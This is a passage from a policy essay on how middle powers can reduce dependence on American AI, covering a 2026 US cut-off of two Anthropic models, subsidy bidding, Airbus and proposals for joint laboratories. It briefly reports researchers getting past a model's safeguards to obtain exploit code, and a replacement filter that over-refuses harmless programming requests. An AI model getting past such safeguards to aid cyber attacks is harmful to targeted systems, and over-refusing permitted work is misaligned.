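| What the country relies on | If the company worsens its terms | If the American government orders a cut-off |
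|---|---|---|
| A model on an American company's machines | Switch to a competitor | Access stops at once, and competitors may have to stop too |
| Rented machines in an American-owned data centre at home | Move the data and software elsewhere, which is slow | The owner has to obey, although the machines are in the country |
| American chips that the country owns | Pay more for the next order | Existing chips keep working, but the next order may not arrive |
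| A downloaded open-weight model | Keep the copy and perhaps lose later versions | The same |

Data can be at risk even when the service continues. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, has warned that American authorities can demand data that Microsoft and Amazon store in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

### Paying the same suppliers

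Nvidia has encouraged governments to build separately. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs its own AI. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors to expect more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year, over twice as much as the previous year.

Separate programmes can need more chips than a shared one. Suppose each of ten countries needs 1,000 chips in its busiest week but only 400 on average. Acting separately, they would buy 10,000 between them. If their busy weeks fall at different times, they might manage with 5,000 shared chips, and Nvidia would sell half as many.

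But governments didn't create Nvidia's position. Its total revenue was about $130 billion in the year before Kress's forecast, most of it from private customers, so it would remain the leading supplier even if every national programme closed. A country that buys its own chips may also become less dependent on other companies. If it runs an open-weight model on them, it doesn't need OpenAI's permission or Microsoft's data centres. It still depends on its chip supplier, but losing that supplier wouldn't hurt until the chips needed replacing, whereas losing access to a hosted model could hurt overnight.

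Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu examined these layers of dependence in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). They surveyed the AI machines that the largest cloud companies offered around the world to find out which country each data centre was in, which country's company owned it, and which country's company supplied its chips. The New York Times used the team's data in 2025 to report that only 32 countries had such data centres, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of those that other organisations can use for AI work.

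A minister can open a data centre and count it as national capacity, yet have only the authority over its use that the law or the contract provides. The survey may slightly understate states' power, because it covers commercial clouds but not public supercomputers like the Swiss one that trained Apertus. But public supercomputers seldom serve a whole economy, so the finding about ownership probably holds for most everyday use of AI.

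### Offers to one country at a time

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and raise money for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres, which began in the United States. OpenAI planned to start with ten partnerships and said it would coordinate them with the American government.

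The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, builds the data centre there, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it hosts. The country gets nearby computing power and early access to the technology, and OpenAI gets a site, electricity and a customer.

An offer like this can be good for the country that accepts it. But the company knows what it has offered every government, while each government may know only its own terms. A ministry negotiating for the first time can't easily tell whether it got a good price, or whether a neighbouring country got the right to test the models, which the ministry never thought to request.

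### Buying the company a country has helped

Governments may also pay to develop a company that a larger one then buys. Silo AI, the Finnish laboratory that helps lead OpenEuroLLM, worked with the University of Turku to train open models for Nordic and other European languages. It used LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that the EU and a group of European countries paid for. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI for about $665 million.

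The public kept some of the benefits. The models were already open, so anyone could keep using them, and Silo AI continued to work on European projects. AMD is also Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, so the purchase may have made that market slightly less concentrated. But Finland and its partners lost any prospect of the work growing into an independent company, and AMD now decides what the team does.

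Chatham House, a London think tank, describes Google's purchase of DeepMind as a similar warning for Britain, and advises governments to give themselves the power to block such sales. But blocking sales discourages investment, because founders and investors put money into start-ups partly in the hope of selling them. Separate national efforts make takeovers more likely if each country supports a company too small to refuse a large offer, because a buyer can then deal with the companies one by one. Britain's Sovereign AI fund holds a right of first refusal in some start-ups, but that doesn't let it stop a sale.

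### Bidding for a data centre

A company can gain when countries compete to host its projects. Suppose a company plans to build one data centre abroad, and four countries want to host it. The data centre would be worth 10 to the host country, counting taxes, jobs and priority use of the machines. The company needs a subsidy of 2 to make the project worthwhile.

If one country offers 5, another can offer 6 and still gain 4. The bidding continues until the winner gains almost nothing. If the winner pays 9.9, it gains 0.1, and the company receives 7.9 more than it needed.

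Now suppose the four countries negotiate as one buyer. The company will accept anything above 2, and the countries will pay anything below 10. If they split the difference, the subsidy is 6 and the countries keep 4, or 1 each if they share it equally.

Separate bidding can be even worse when governments don't know exactly what a data centre is worth. Say the true value is 10 in every country, but the four governments estimate it at 7, 9, 11 and 13. The government that estimated 11 drops out at that price, so the most optimistic one wins at just over 11 and loses about 1, a result economists call the winner's curse.

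| Situation | Subsidy | What the countries gain in total |
|---|---|---|
| Four countries bid and know the true value | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Four countries bid with mistaken estimates | About 11 | About −1 |
| Four countries negotiate together | 6 | 4 |
| Two companies compete for one site the countries offer jointly | About 2 | About 8 |

Countries benefit more from competition between companies than from joining together. If companies are short of electricity and suitable land, a country with plenty of both can do well alone. The UAE was in that position when it negotiated.

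A joint buyer also has to include most of the serious hosts. If a fifth country outside the group offers 9.9, the company can go there instead. The four members have to agree on which of them gets the data centre and how that country compensates the others.

Besides subsidies, a country could offer a developer light inspections, or drop a demand that it submit its models for testing. Such promises cost the treasury nothing at the time, so a finance minister may prefer them to cash. Bidding for companies could therefore weaken safety rules even in countries that have no AI developer of their own to protect.

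### The June 2026 cut-off

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government early access to powerful AI models. The order also ruled out any compulsory licence for releasing such models. Ten days later the government used export controls to take two models off the market.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had strong filters against use in cyber attacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside teams that had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

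According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

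The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026).

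Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same weaknesses. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. If the report is right, the order took a useful tool from foreign defenders but kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi instead.

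The company then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious ways round its safeguards quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos returned first to the American organisations while Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners with the government.

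OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, faced a softer restriction. On 26 June, OpenAI released it to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limit, and that the company didn't want such a process to become the long-term default because the process keeps good tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

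After more testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre, OpenAI announced that the model would be available to everyone from 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that companies alone decide when to release a model and need no permission. That may be correct in law, but the government made its request to OpenAI while a competitor's best models were still off the public market, and few companies would have treated it as optional.

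### How other governments responded

Britain spent the first weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report cited in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed nobody but said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (*Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

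The G7 leaders met in France that week and discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the restricted models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the talks. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron of France had already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The summit ended with a promise of closer coordination and some studies of AI's effects on finance and jobs, but the leaders were still working on the access scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

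Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few people abroad had come to rely on it. But in August the British government was urgently assessing what the economy would lose without new American models, according to Financial Times reporting in Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*.

### Who had the power to decide

Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers, said so publicly, and still cut them off the same evening. Amodei could talk to Macron about access but couldn't restore it. In June, at least, foreign customers' dependence on the American government mattered more than their dependence on the company.

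Companies still had some power. Amazon's warning helped prompt the order, and OpenAI and Anthropic both negotiated directly with officials over the release of their models. Foreign governments had to rely on diplomacy, and Britain's attempt failed. American companies and the American government influence each other's decisions, which other countries mostly have to accept.

Companies can also respond differently to the same government. Anthropic left the British institute out of the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September, but OpenAI had given the institute early access to its new model, Astra, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. For a short time, a country could get access from one American company when another withheld it. Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to wait, so having two suppliers no longer helped.

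Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging. Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners, so Americans lost the models too, which means a ban also hurts the country that imposes it. But this protects foreign users only when a product is sold to the public. A company that supplies a model to a list of named organisations can easily leave the foreign ones off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Models released this way are often the ones defenders most want.

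The cut-off also had a benefit for safety. The American government had the power to stop a model's sale, which Britain's institute lacked, and the developer improved the model's safeguards before it returned. Anthropic itself believes that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a clear and fair procedure. The June order had no such procedure, and the British institute, which knew the model's safeguards well, had no formal part in suspending the model or bringing it back.

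### Becoming hard to cut off

A country might protect itself by supplying something the United States needs. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recommend this in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). They first consider four possible futures, which differ in how fast the best models improve and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between those models and cheap or open alternatives.

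The most dangerous future for middle powers, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, combines fast progress with a large premium. A few companies learn to protect their discoveries, cheap copies fall behind, and the United States is able to ration access and has a reason to. The other three futures are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In two of the four, the premium is small, so a country that loses access to an American model can replace it with one nearly as good.

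Winter-Levy argues that control of an important point in the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in the worst ones. The strongest example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Britain has adopted the same idea. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords after the cut-off that the government wanted to offer technologies "that no one else can do without".

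The advice is good for countries that already have such a company, but hard for others to follow. TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, has operated in Taiwan since 1987, and its importance grew over decades. Nobody knows which component will be scarce in ten years. If many countries choose the same one, it stops being scarce, so the strategy works better when they choose different components.

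A threat also has to be believable. If the Netherlands withheld machines from chipmakers, chips would become scarcer for Dutch buyers too, and Washington could retaliate over trade or defence. Leverage probably works best as a deterrent, when officials planning a cut-off know that it could hurt their own interests. As well as access, a country could ask for a guaranteed right for its evaluation body to test new models, which might do more for safety than an earlier delivery date.

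### Siding with one superpower

Chatham House thinks the most sensible choice for many middle powers is to align deliberately with the United States or China. A country that does this gives up the hope of independence but gets advanced models, investment and lower costs without paying to develop the technology. Its example is the UAE, which used its money, energy and location to get good terms.

Chatham House also warns that a junior partner has little room to object if the superpower's priorities change, may have to accept the superpower's standards, and loses access to the rival's technology. It therefore advises countries to put guarantees of access into formal agreements and to keep enough expertise at home to be able to leave the partnership.

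The June order strongly supports that advice. It applied to every foreign national, however friendly their government. Britain relies on the United States for its nuclear deterrent and shares intelligence with it, yet couldn't get an exemption. A written guarantee might have helped, though a government that invokes national security can usually get out of a contract. Alignment may still be reasonable for a country with few alternatives, as long as its government plans for an interruption.

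Researchers in Europe disagree about whether to seek better access to American AI models or build alternatives. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can match models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models itself, because the United States can switch its own off at any time. Röttger is probably right that Europe can't match the most advanced models for now, but his plan depends on Europe being willing to carry out its threats.

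### Owning part of the developer

A country could buy shares in a foreign AI company instead of competing with it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes making this the normal way to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the work.

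Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company in which any one foreign country could own a stake of up to perhaps 20%. The American government could still delay unsafe products or halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would spread its data centres over several countries, partly so that those countries could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

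Bostrom argues that shareholder ownership of AI companies is fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans owned a national project in equal parts, 4.2% of the world's people would share all of it, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Share ownership worldwide is also very unequal, but Bostrom puts its coefficient lower, at about 0.90 to 0.92. By the same calculation, a project belonging to a country of five million people would have a coefficient above 0.999.

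Profit and influence often don't come together, though the measure treats them as if they did. In Bostrom's example, a company has three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Founders with 1,001 shares of the top class could outvote the owners of a million ordinary ones. He would prefer both money and votes to be widely spread, and suggests reserving the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. That would give governments a reason to join one.

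The June episode shows a bigger gap in Bostrom's proposal. He wants the host government to give up its power to take the company, but not its power to control what the company sells. The government could still ban exports without taking anyone's shares, and a foreign fund that owned a tenth of Anthropic would have lost access to Fable on 12 June like everyone else.

Shares are better as insurance against economic loss. If AI moves income from a country's workers to a few American companies, the country loses tax revenue but gains on its investment. The investment would have to be large, though. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion in September 2026, so Britain's entire £500 million fund would have bought about 0.07% of it. A government with a much larger stake could lose money whenever its regulators delayed a dangerous model.

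### Keeping a fallback

A national institution can also maintain a substitute for foreign AI in case access fails or becomes too expensive. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* that Carney wants countries and companies to have "redundancy and diversity" in AI. This aim is more modest than matching the frontier, and a country can pursue it without anyone else's agreement.

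A substitute for a foreign model helps a country bargain even if the country never switches to it. Suppose the foreign model is worth 10 a year to the country and no competitor will sell it anything similar. Without a substitute, the supplier can charge almost 10. If the country can run an open-weight model worth 7, it gains only 3 from the foreign one and won't pay more than that. The same reasoning applies to other terms, such as whether the supplier lets the country's officials inspect its safety tests.

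That difference of 3 is a version of Carnegie's frontier premium. If the better model improves until it is worth 20 while the substitute is still worth 7, the supplier can charge up to 13. So a fallback protects a country least when the premium is large, which is when the country most needs protection.

A country's fallback doesn't have to be a model it trained itself. In June, Kimi K2.7 would have been a better substitute for Fable than a public model like Apertus. A country would have been better protected if it had stored copies of several good open-weight models, controlled enough computers to run them, and had staff who had practised switching to them. These models would still have been a poor replacement for Mythos in serious cyber defence.

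Downloaded models also become outdated. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the cut-off that Europe needs several developers of its own in case companies stop releasing open-weight models. If they did, a country with a training team could keep improving the last good model it had downloaded.

Many countries can keep an open model as a fallback, since one country's use of it doesn't reduce its availability to others. They would still compete for chips, and if they all stored the same Chinese model, they would share its faults. But if a company can't overcharge one country because that country has a substitute, it will find it harder to overcharge the next, especially if the first country shows others how to switch.

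## How countries could coordinate

A country can store a copy of an open-weight model on its own. Paying for a frontier model, or setting terms that a large developer has to take seriously, usually requires several countries to keep working together. Many governments want this kind of cooperation, but that doesn't guarantee it will happen.

### Stags and rabbits

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that international competition over AI is more like a "stag hunt" than a race. In this game, based on a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all help, or each can catch a rabbit alone. It is stable for everyone to hunt the stag or for everyone to hunt rabbits, because in either case no hunter gains by switching alone. All the hunters prefer the stag, but one who doubts that the others will help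 has good reason to take a rabbit.

Babic and Wong have the United States and China in mind, but the game describes a joint laboratory of middle powers at least as well. Suppose the laboratory is worth 10 to each member if all of them stay until it has a working model, and nothing if anyone leaves early. A country could instead make a separate deal worth 4 with an American supplier. If p is the chance that all its partners stay, joining is worth 10p, so the country should join only if p is above 40%.

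That bar gets harder to meet as a group grows, because the chance that every partner stays falls quickly. If a country has five partners, and each is 90% likely to stay whatever the others do, the chance that all five stay is 0.9^5, or 59%. With nine partners it is 39%, and the country should take the separate deal even though each partner is fairly reliable.

An outsider can break up the group by offering a member a better alternative to cooperating. If the United States raised its offer to 6, a country with five partners would need to be 60% confident that all five would cooperate, but would be only 59% confident. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects Washington to make such offers, for example by offering Britain large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. The other members can foresee this, so they have less reason to trust Britain.

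Countries may already face pressure not to join rival groups. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a laboratory with no connection to China. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

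A project is much more likely to last if it can survive one member leaving. In the five-partner example, there is a 92% chance that at least four stay. Members would have to pay for spare capacity, such as a second data centre, and they would also create a new temptation.

### Free-riding and national shares

Nobody can free-ride in a strict stag hunt, because the hunt fails without every hunter. But if a laboratory can manage without one member, each country may hope to be the one that stays out. Suppose membership costs 3 and the finished model is worth 13 to any country that uses it. A member gains 10, but if the laboratory releases the model with open weights, a country that never joined gains 13.

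Brookings proposes giving countries that contribute money, energy, data or orders matching rights to the shared machines and inventions. This would make free-riding harder, but it would give up one of the main attractions of public AI, which is that anyone can use and inspect a model like Apertus. A compromise would be to give members the newest model first and publish it later if it isn't dangerous.

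Even countries that are willing to pay may disagree about where to spend the money. A minister can defend a data centre at home more easily than one abroad. Brookings criticises EU members for still competing over who hosts the machines, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer main sites than there are members, because a laboratory needs many good researchers working together, so some governments would be paying for buildings in other countries. Tan and colleagues would avoid permanent national quotas so that work can move to whoever does it best. Both proposals would help the laboratory but make it harder for a finance minister to agree to join.

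### How Airbus survived

Supporters of a joint AI laboratory often cite Airbus. In the 1960s American companies, above all Boeing, dominated the airliner market, while European manufacturers built competing models in small numbers. In September 1967 the French, British and West German governments agreed to develop a large airliner together, the A300. France and Britain would each do 37.5% of the work on the airframe and West Germany 25%, and Britain's Rolls-Royce would build the engines.

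Britain withdrew from the Airbus project in April 1969. The government doubted that the plane would sell, and the partners had made it smaller, so it no longer needed the new Rolls-Royce engine, which was what Britain had wanted most. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed as a subcontractor, using its own money and some from the West German government. France and West Germany continued as equal partners and founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970. The Spanish company CASA joined a year later with a 4.2% stake.

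Governments paid for much of the development with loans that the manufacturers repaid from the sale of each aircraft. If a model sold badly, governments got less back, so taxpayers carried a large part of the risk. Each country also came to specialise. According to Tan and colleagues, France made the avionics and assembled the aircraft, Germany built fuselages, Britain wings and Spain tail sections.

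The A300 entered service in 1974, and within two years orders had almost stopped. In 1977 Airbus lent four aircraft to an American airline, Eastern, for a six-month trial, and the next year Eastern bought 23. Britain returned in January 1979, when the state-owned British Aerospace took a 20% share. By waiting, the British government had avoided some of the riskiest years, but it came back with little more than half its original share. That was a reasonable way to treat a country that had left, since it rewarded the countries that had stayed but still let Britain back in.

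In 2003, 33 years after its foundation, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. But its giant A380 was about two years late, partly because engineers in Germany and France designed parts of it with different versions of the same software and the wiring didn't fit. Airbus stopped making the plane in 2021 after selling too few to recover the cost. The World Trade Organization ruled that some of the state loans were illegal subsidies, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. It also ruled against American support for Boeing.

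Some of the governments that backed Airbus also backed Unidata, the joint computer venture that France abandoned in 1975, so neither history shows whether a joint AI laboratory would last. Brookings compares Airbus with a more recent failure, Gaia-X, a project to link European cloud services. Airbus had its own company, capital, customers with binding orders and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft, while Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no product that any one organisation had to deliver.

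### How AI differs from airliners

Tan and colleagues acknowledge several differences between the aircraft and AI industries. Airbus could take decades to catch up because airliners change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months. Airbus also had few customers, many of them national airlines that governments could influence. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people, and governments can't tell those people which chatbot to prefer. One difference favours AI, because a new laboratory can start from a good open-weight model, whereas a manufacturer in 1965 couldn't copy a Boeing 707.

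AI development is also harder to divide among countries than aircraft manufacturing. Airbus can make a wing in Wales and send it to Toulouse. Countries can't split a single training run in the same way, but they can divide the stages, with one preparing data, another training the model and a third testing it.

Airbus also relied on American suppliers, including General Electric, which made the A300's engines. The United States allowed this even though the A300 competed with American aircraft. A joint AI laboratory would similarly need the United States to let it buy Nvidia chips. Leicht doubts that if Washington restricted exports of its best models, it would still freely sell allies the chips to build their own.

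The comparison with Airbus is weakest on safety. Regulators had to certify the A300 before it could carry passengers, but few governments have similar powers over AI models. An unsafe airliner also mainly endangers the people on board and beneath it, whereas a frontier model could harm people in countries that never bought it.

### Four designs for a joint laboratory

The proposals for a joint laboratory differ most in how much countries would risk at the start. Tan and colleagues would begin with two existing labs and a team of ten. The team would build a first product from open models in three months, using about 100,000 chip-hours at a cost of roughly $150,000. The joint company would then grow to only about four labs. These would share the expensive pre-training and offer one product, while a body in each country would adapt the models to local needs and run them.

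Starting small is a sensible answer to the stag hunt, because countries can learn whether their partners are reliable before they have much to lose. But a successful pilot wouldn't prove much about the later stages. Tan and colleagues mention $2 billion as the price of a leading model, more than 13,000 times the pilot's computing bill. A government willing to risk the smaller sum may well refuse to risk the larger one.

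Abecassis and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, propose a joint laboratory that would aim for the frontier from the beginning. It would combine members' computing power, data and researchers, and give each country access according to what it contributed. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is a little misleading as a guide to how many would join the laboratory, because it includes people who left Canada or India long ago for jobs in California.

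The laboratory would bet partly on research that needs less computing power than the leaders use. If the bet failed, Abecassis and colleagues think members would still have trained people, useful data and better infrastructure. Leicht disagrees. He argues that a second-rate substitute wouldn't protect anyone if the United States rationed its best models, and that importing them would be cheaper if it didn't. This overstates the case, because even a weaker substitute has some bargaining value, but an open-weight model can provide that value for far less money.

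### The $500 billion version

Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, estimated what a serious attempt to reach the AI frontier would cost over four years. The items in the estimate add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About three million AI chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and regions | 80 |
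| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and power grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the early work | 3 |

Leicht warns that the figures for chips and data centres could be far off, though probably not by a factor of ten. The staff budget is high because the project would recruit from the leading American companies and, having no valuable shares to offer, would have to match their pay in cash. The recruits would also know their former employers' methods, and Leicht describes hiring them as a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage.

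The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core of a coalition. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but Leicht thinks they depend too much on American protection to be reliable founders. If Washington blocked chip exports, the coalition would withhold the machines and materials that American chip companies need. Brookings considers such threats unwise because they would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

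To discourage defection, Leicht proposes making members commit money that they can't take back, and lose their shares in the laboratory if they leave early. In the stag hunt, this rule gives members more reason to stay but makes other countries less willing to join. Suppose each country pays 3 on joining and the laboratory spends it. A member that leaves for a deal worth 4 is left with 1, while one that stays gets 10 if the project succeeds and loses 3 if it collapses. Members should therefore stay if they are more than 31% confident in their partners. But a country that hasn't joined yet can still get the full 4, so it needs 54% confidence to join, up from 40% when a failed project returned everyone's money.

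Leicht offers the essay either as a plan or as a way to show that the idea is impossible by setting out what it would take. For now, Leicht expects governments to refuse the cost and sees negotiated access to American models as a reasonable bet. The second reading is more convincing, because the core members would have to agree on a sum that many of them have never spent together, and keep paying for four years while the United States tempted them to leave.

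### An alliance led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes including the United States instead of competing with it. American and allied governments would join the leading companies in a partnership like the one that developed the F-35 fighter jet, in which partner countries shared costs in return for work and early access. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw.

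Belfield's proposal focuses more on safety than the other three. A pilot project would assess the risks of a training run in advance and test the model before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects, partly by getting first or exclusive access to the most advanced chips. It could later reassure rivals such as China by showing them edited test results. Belfield ranks this design above purely private or purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety, but last on feasibility.

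The main difficulty for allies is that they would rely on American goodwill. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb afterwards. In June 2026, the United States cut off its allies from two models without warning. Belfield suggests that allies could gain influence by threatening to build a joint laboratory of their own, but that threat is only as believable as Leicht's $500 billion.

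### Clubs and shared purchasing

Countries can cooperate without a common laboratory. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, and open their public contracts to each other's companies. This cooperation could start with Noetra, a Japanese project that is developing models for robots with money from 44 companies and organisations.

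Governments already have the money for purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, according to Brookings, while the EU's tender for large AI data centres offers at most €10 billion of public money. Only a small part of that €2 trillion could go to AI, but even half a per cent would match the tender every year. The purchases would also give publicly funded models customers, which they often lack. Members that stopped contributing would lose access to shared machines and to the other members' contracts. Decisions about large sums would need more than a simple majority but not unanimity, so one country couldn't block them.

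This scheme doesn't fully solve the cost problem, because Brookings still expects a credible effort to need several hundred billion dollars from public and private sources. Trade rules also limit how far governments can favour friendly suppliers. But a country risks less by joining, because a hospital that buys a Japanese system gets something useful even if South Korea later leaves the group.

*Capability club*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, proposes a still looser arrangement in which the EU would let countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan use its large data centres in return for payment and access to theirs. The members would also do research together. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* would start with only Britain and Canada, which would first work on putting AI to practical use instead of building models.

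ECFR would leave rules for AI until later, because most middle powers currently care more about innovation. It may be right that a club with fewer demands would attract more members. But countries have the most influence over the rules before they admit a new member, and a club that has already promised access to its machines will find it harder to add safety conditions.

| Proposal | Members | Cost | Who controls it | Safety provisions | If a member leaves |
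|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Two labs, then about four, from middle powers | About $150,000 of computing for the pilot | A joint company, with a body in each country | Independent audits in an optional version | No penalty; the company has milestones and a plan for closing |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | Responsible development as a central aim | No specific answer |
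| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia at first | About $500 billion over four years | Founders run it; each government appoints a senior official | Officials pass on safety concerns | It loses its money and shares |
| Belfield | United States, allies and companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The United States, after consulting allies | Risk assessments, repeated tests and strict security | It may go, but access to chips is a reason to stay |
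| Brookings | Europe, Japan and South Korea at first | Several hundred billion dollars | Large majorities for big allocations, specialists for technical choices | Shared testing, and buyers who require security and reliability | It loses shared machines and contracts |
| ECFR | EU and six or so other middle powers | Payments for using each other's machines | Each member keeps its own | Left until later | No specific answer |

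### One more racer or several fewer

A joint laboratory would reduce the number of competitors at the frontier only if it replaced some of them. The middle-power proposals would combine organisations such as Mistral, Cohere and the Apertus team, none of which is at the frontier. The combined laboratory would therefore add one frontier developer if it caught up, and otherwise leave the number unchanged. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, going from five teams to six raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 83%, while merging five teams into three lowers it to 67%. Of the four proposals, only Belfield's partnership plans to absorb the leading developers, and it is also the one that the middle powers can't start by themselves.

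Abecassis and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a frontier laboratory would give its members more weight in negotiations over AI rules, and that it could encourage better practices elsewhere by competing for researchers who care about safety. They also argue that no single government could easily keep the technology to itself, because the laboratory's members would have different interests. Belfield adds that a group of countries would find it hard to start a training run in secret, so rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise.

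These benefits are plausible but uncertain, whereas a successful joint laboratory would directly add another competitor. Members could improve this tradeoff by agreeing in advance to stop if a model failed certain tests. A joint laboratory has an advantage over a national one here, because British testers would have less reason than German officials to overlook a fault to protect jobs in Munich. None of the four proposals sets out such a rule in detail.

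Countries could also build a joint laboratory that doesn't compete to build the most capable AI. It could look for better ways to test models, detect hidden faults or keep AI systems under control, and publish what it found. One good result would help everyone, and the work would survive if a member left. The laboratory would have less bargaining power than one with a frontier model, and it might struggle to hire people who want to work on the most capable systems. But its success would add much less danger than the success of a frontier laboratory.

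### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, no group of countries had set up a laboratory like any of these. Governments had made several smaller arrangements, some of which commit participants to much more than others do.

| Arrangement | Money | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Technology Alliance | No budget in the launch announcement | None in the launch announcement |
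| Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha | $600 million promised by one German investor, within a funding round of up to C$7 billion | Those of a private company to its investors and customers |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Members pay for their own work | None |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | None yet; Britain hopes to negotiate it in 2027 |

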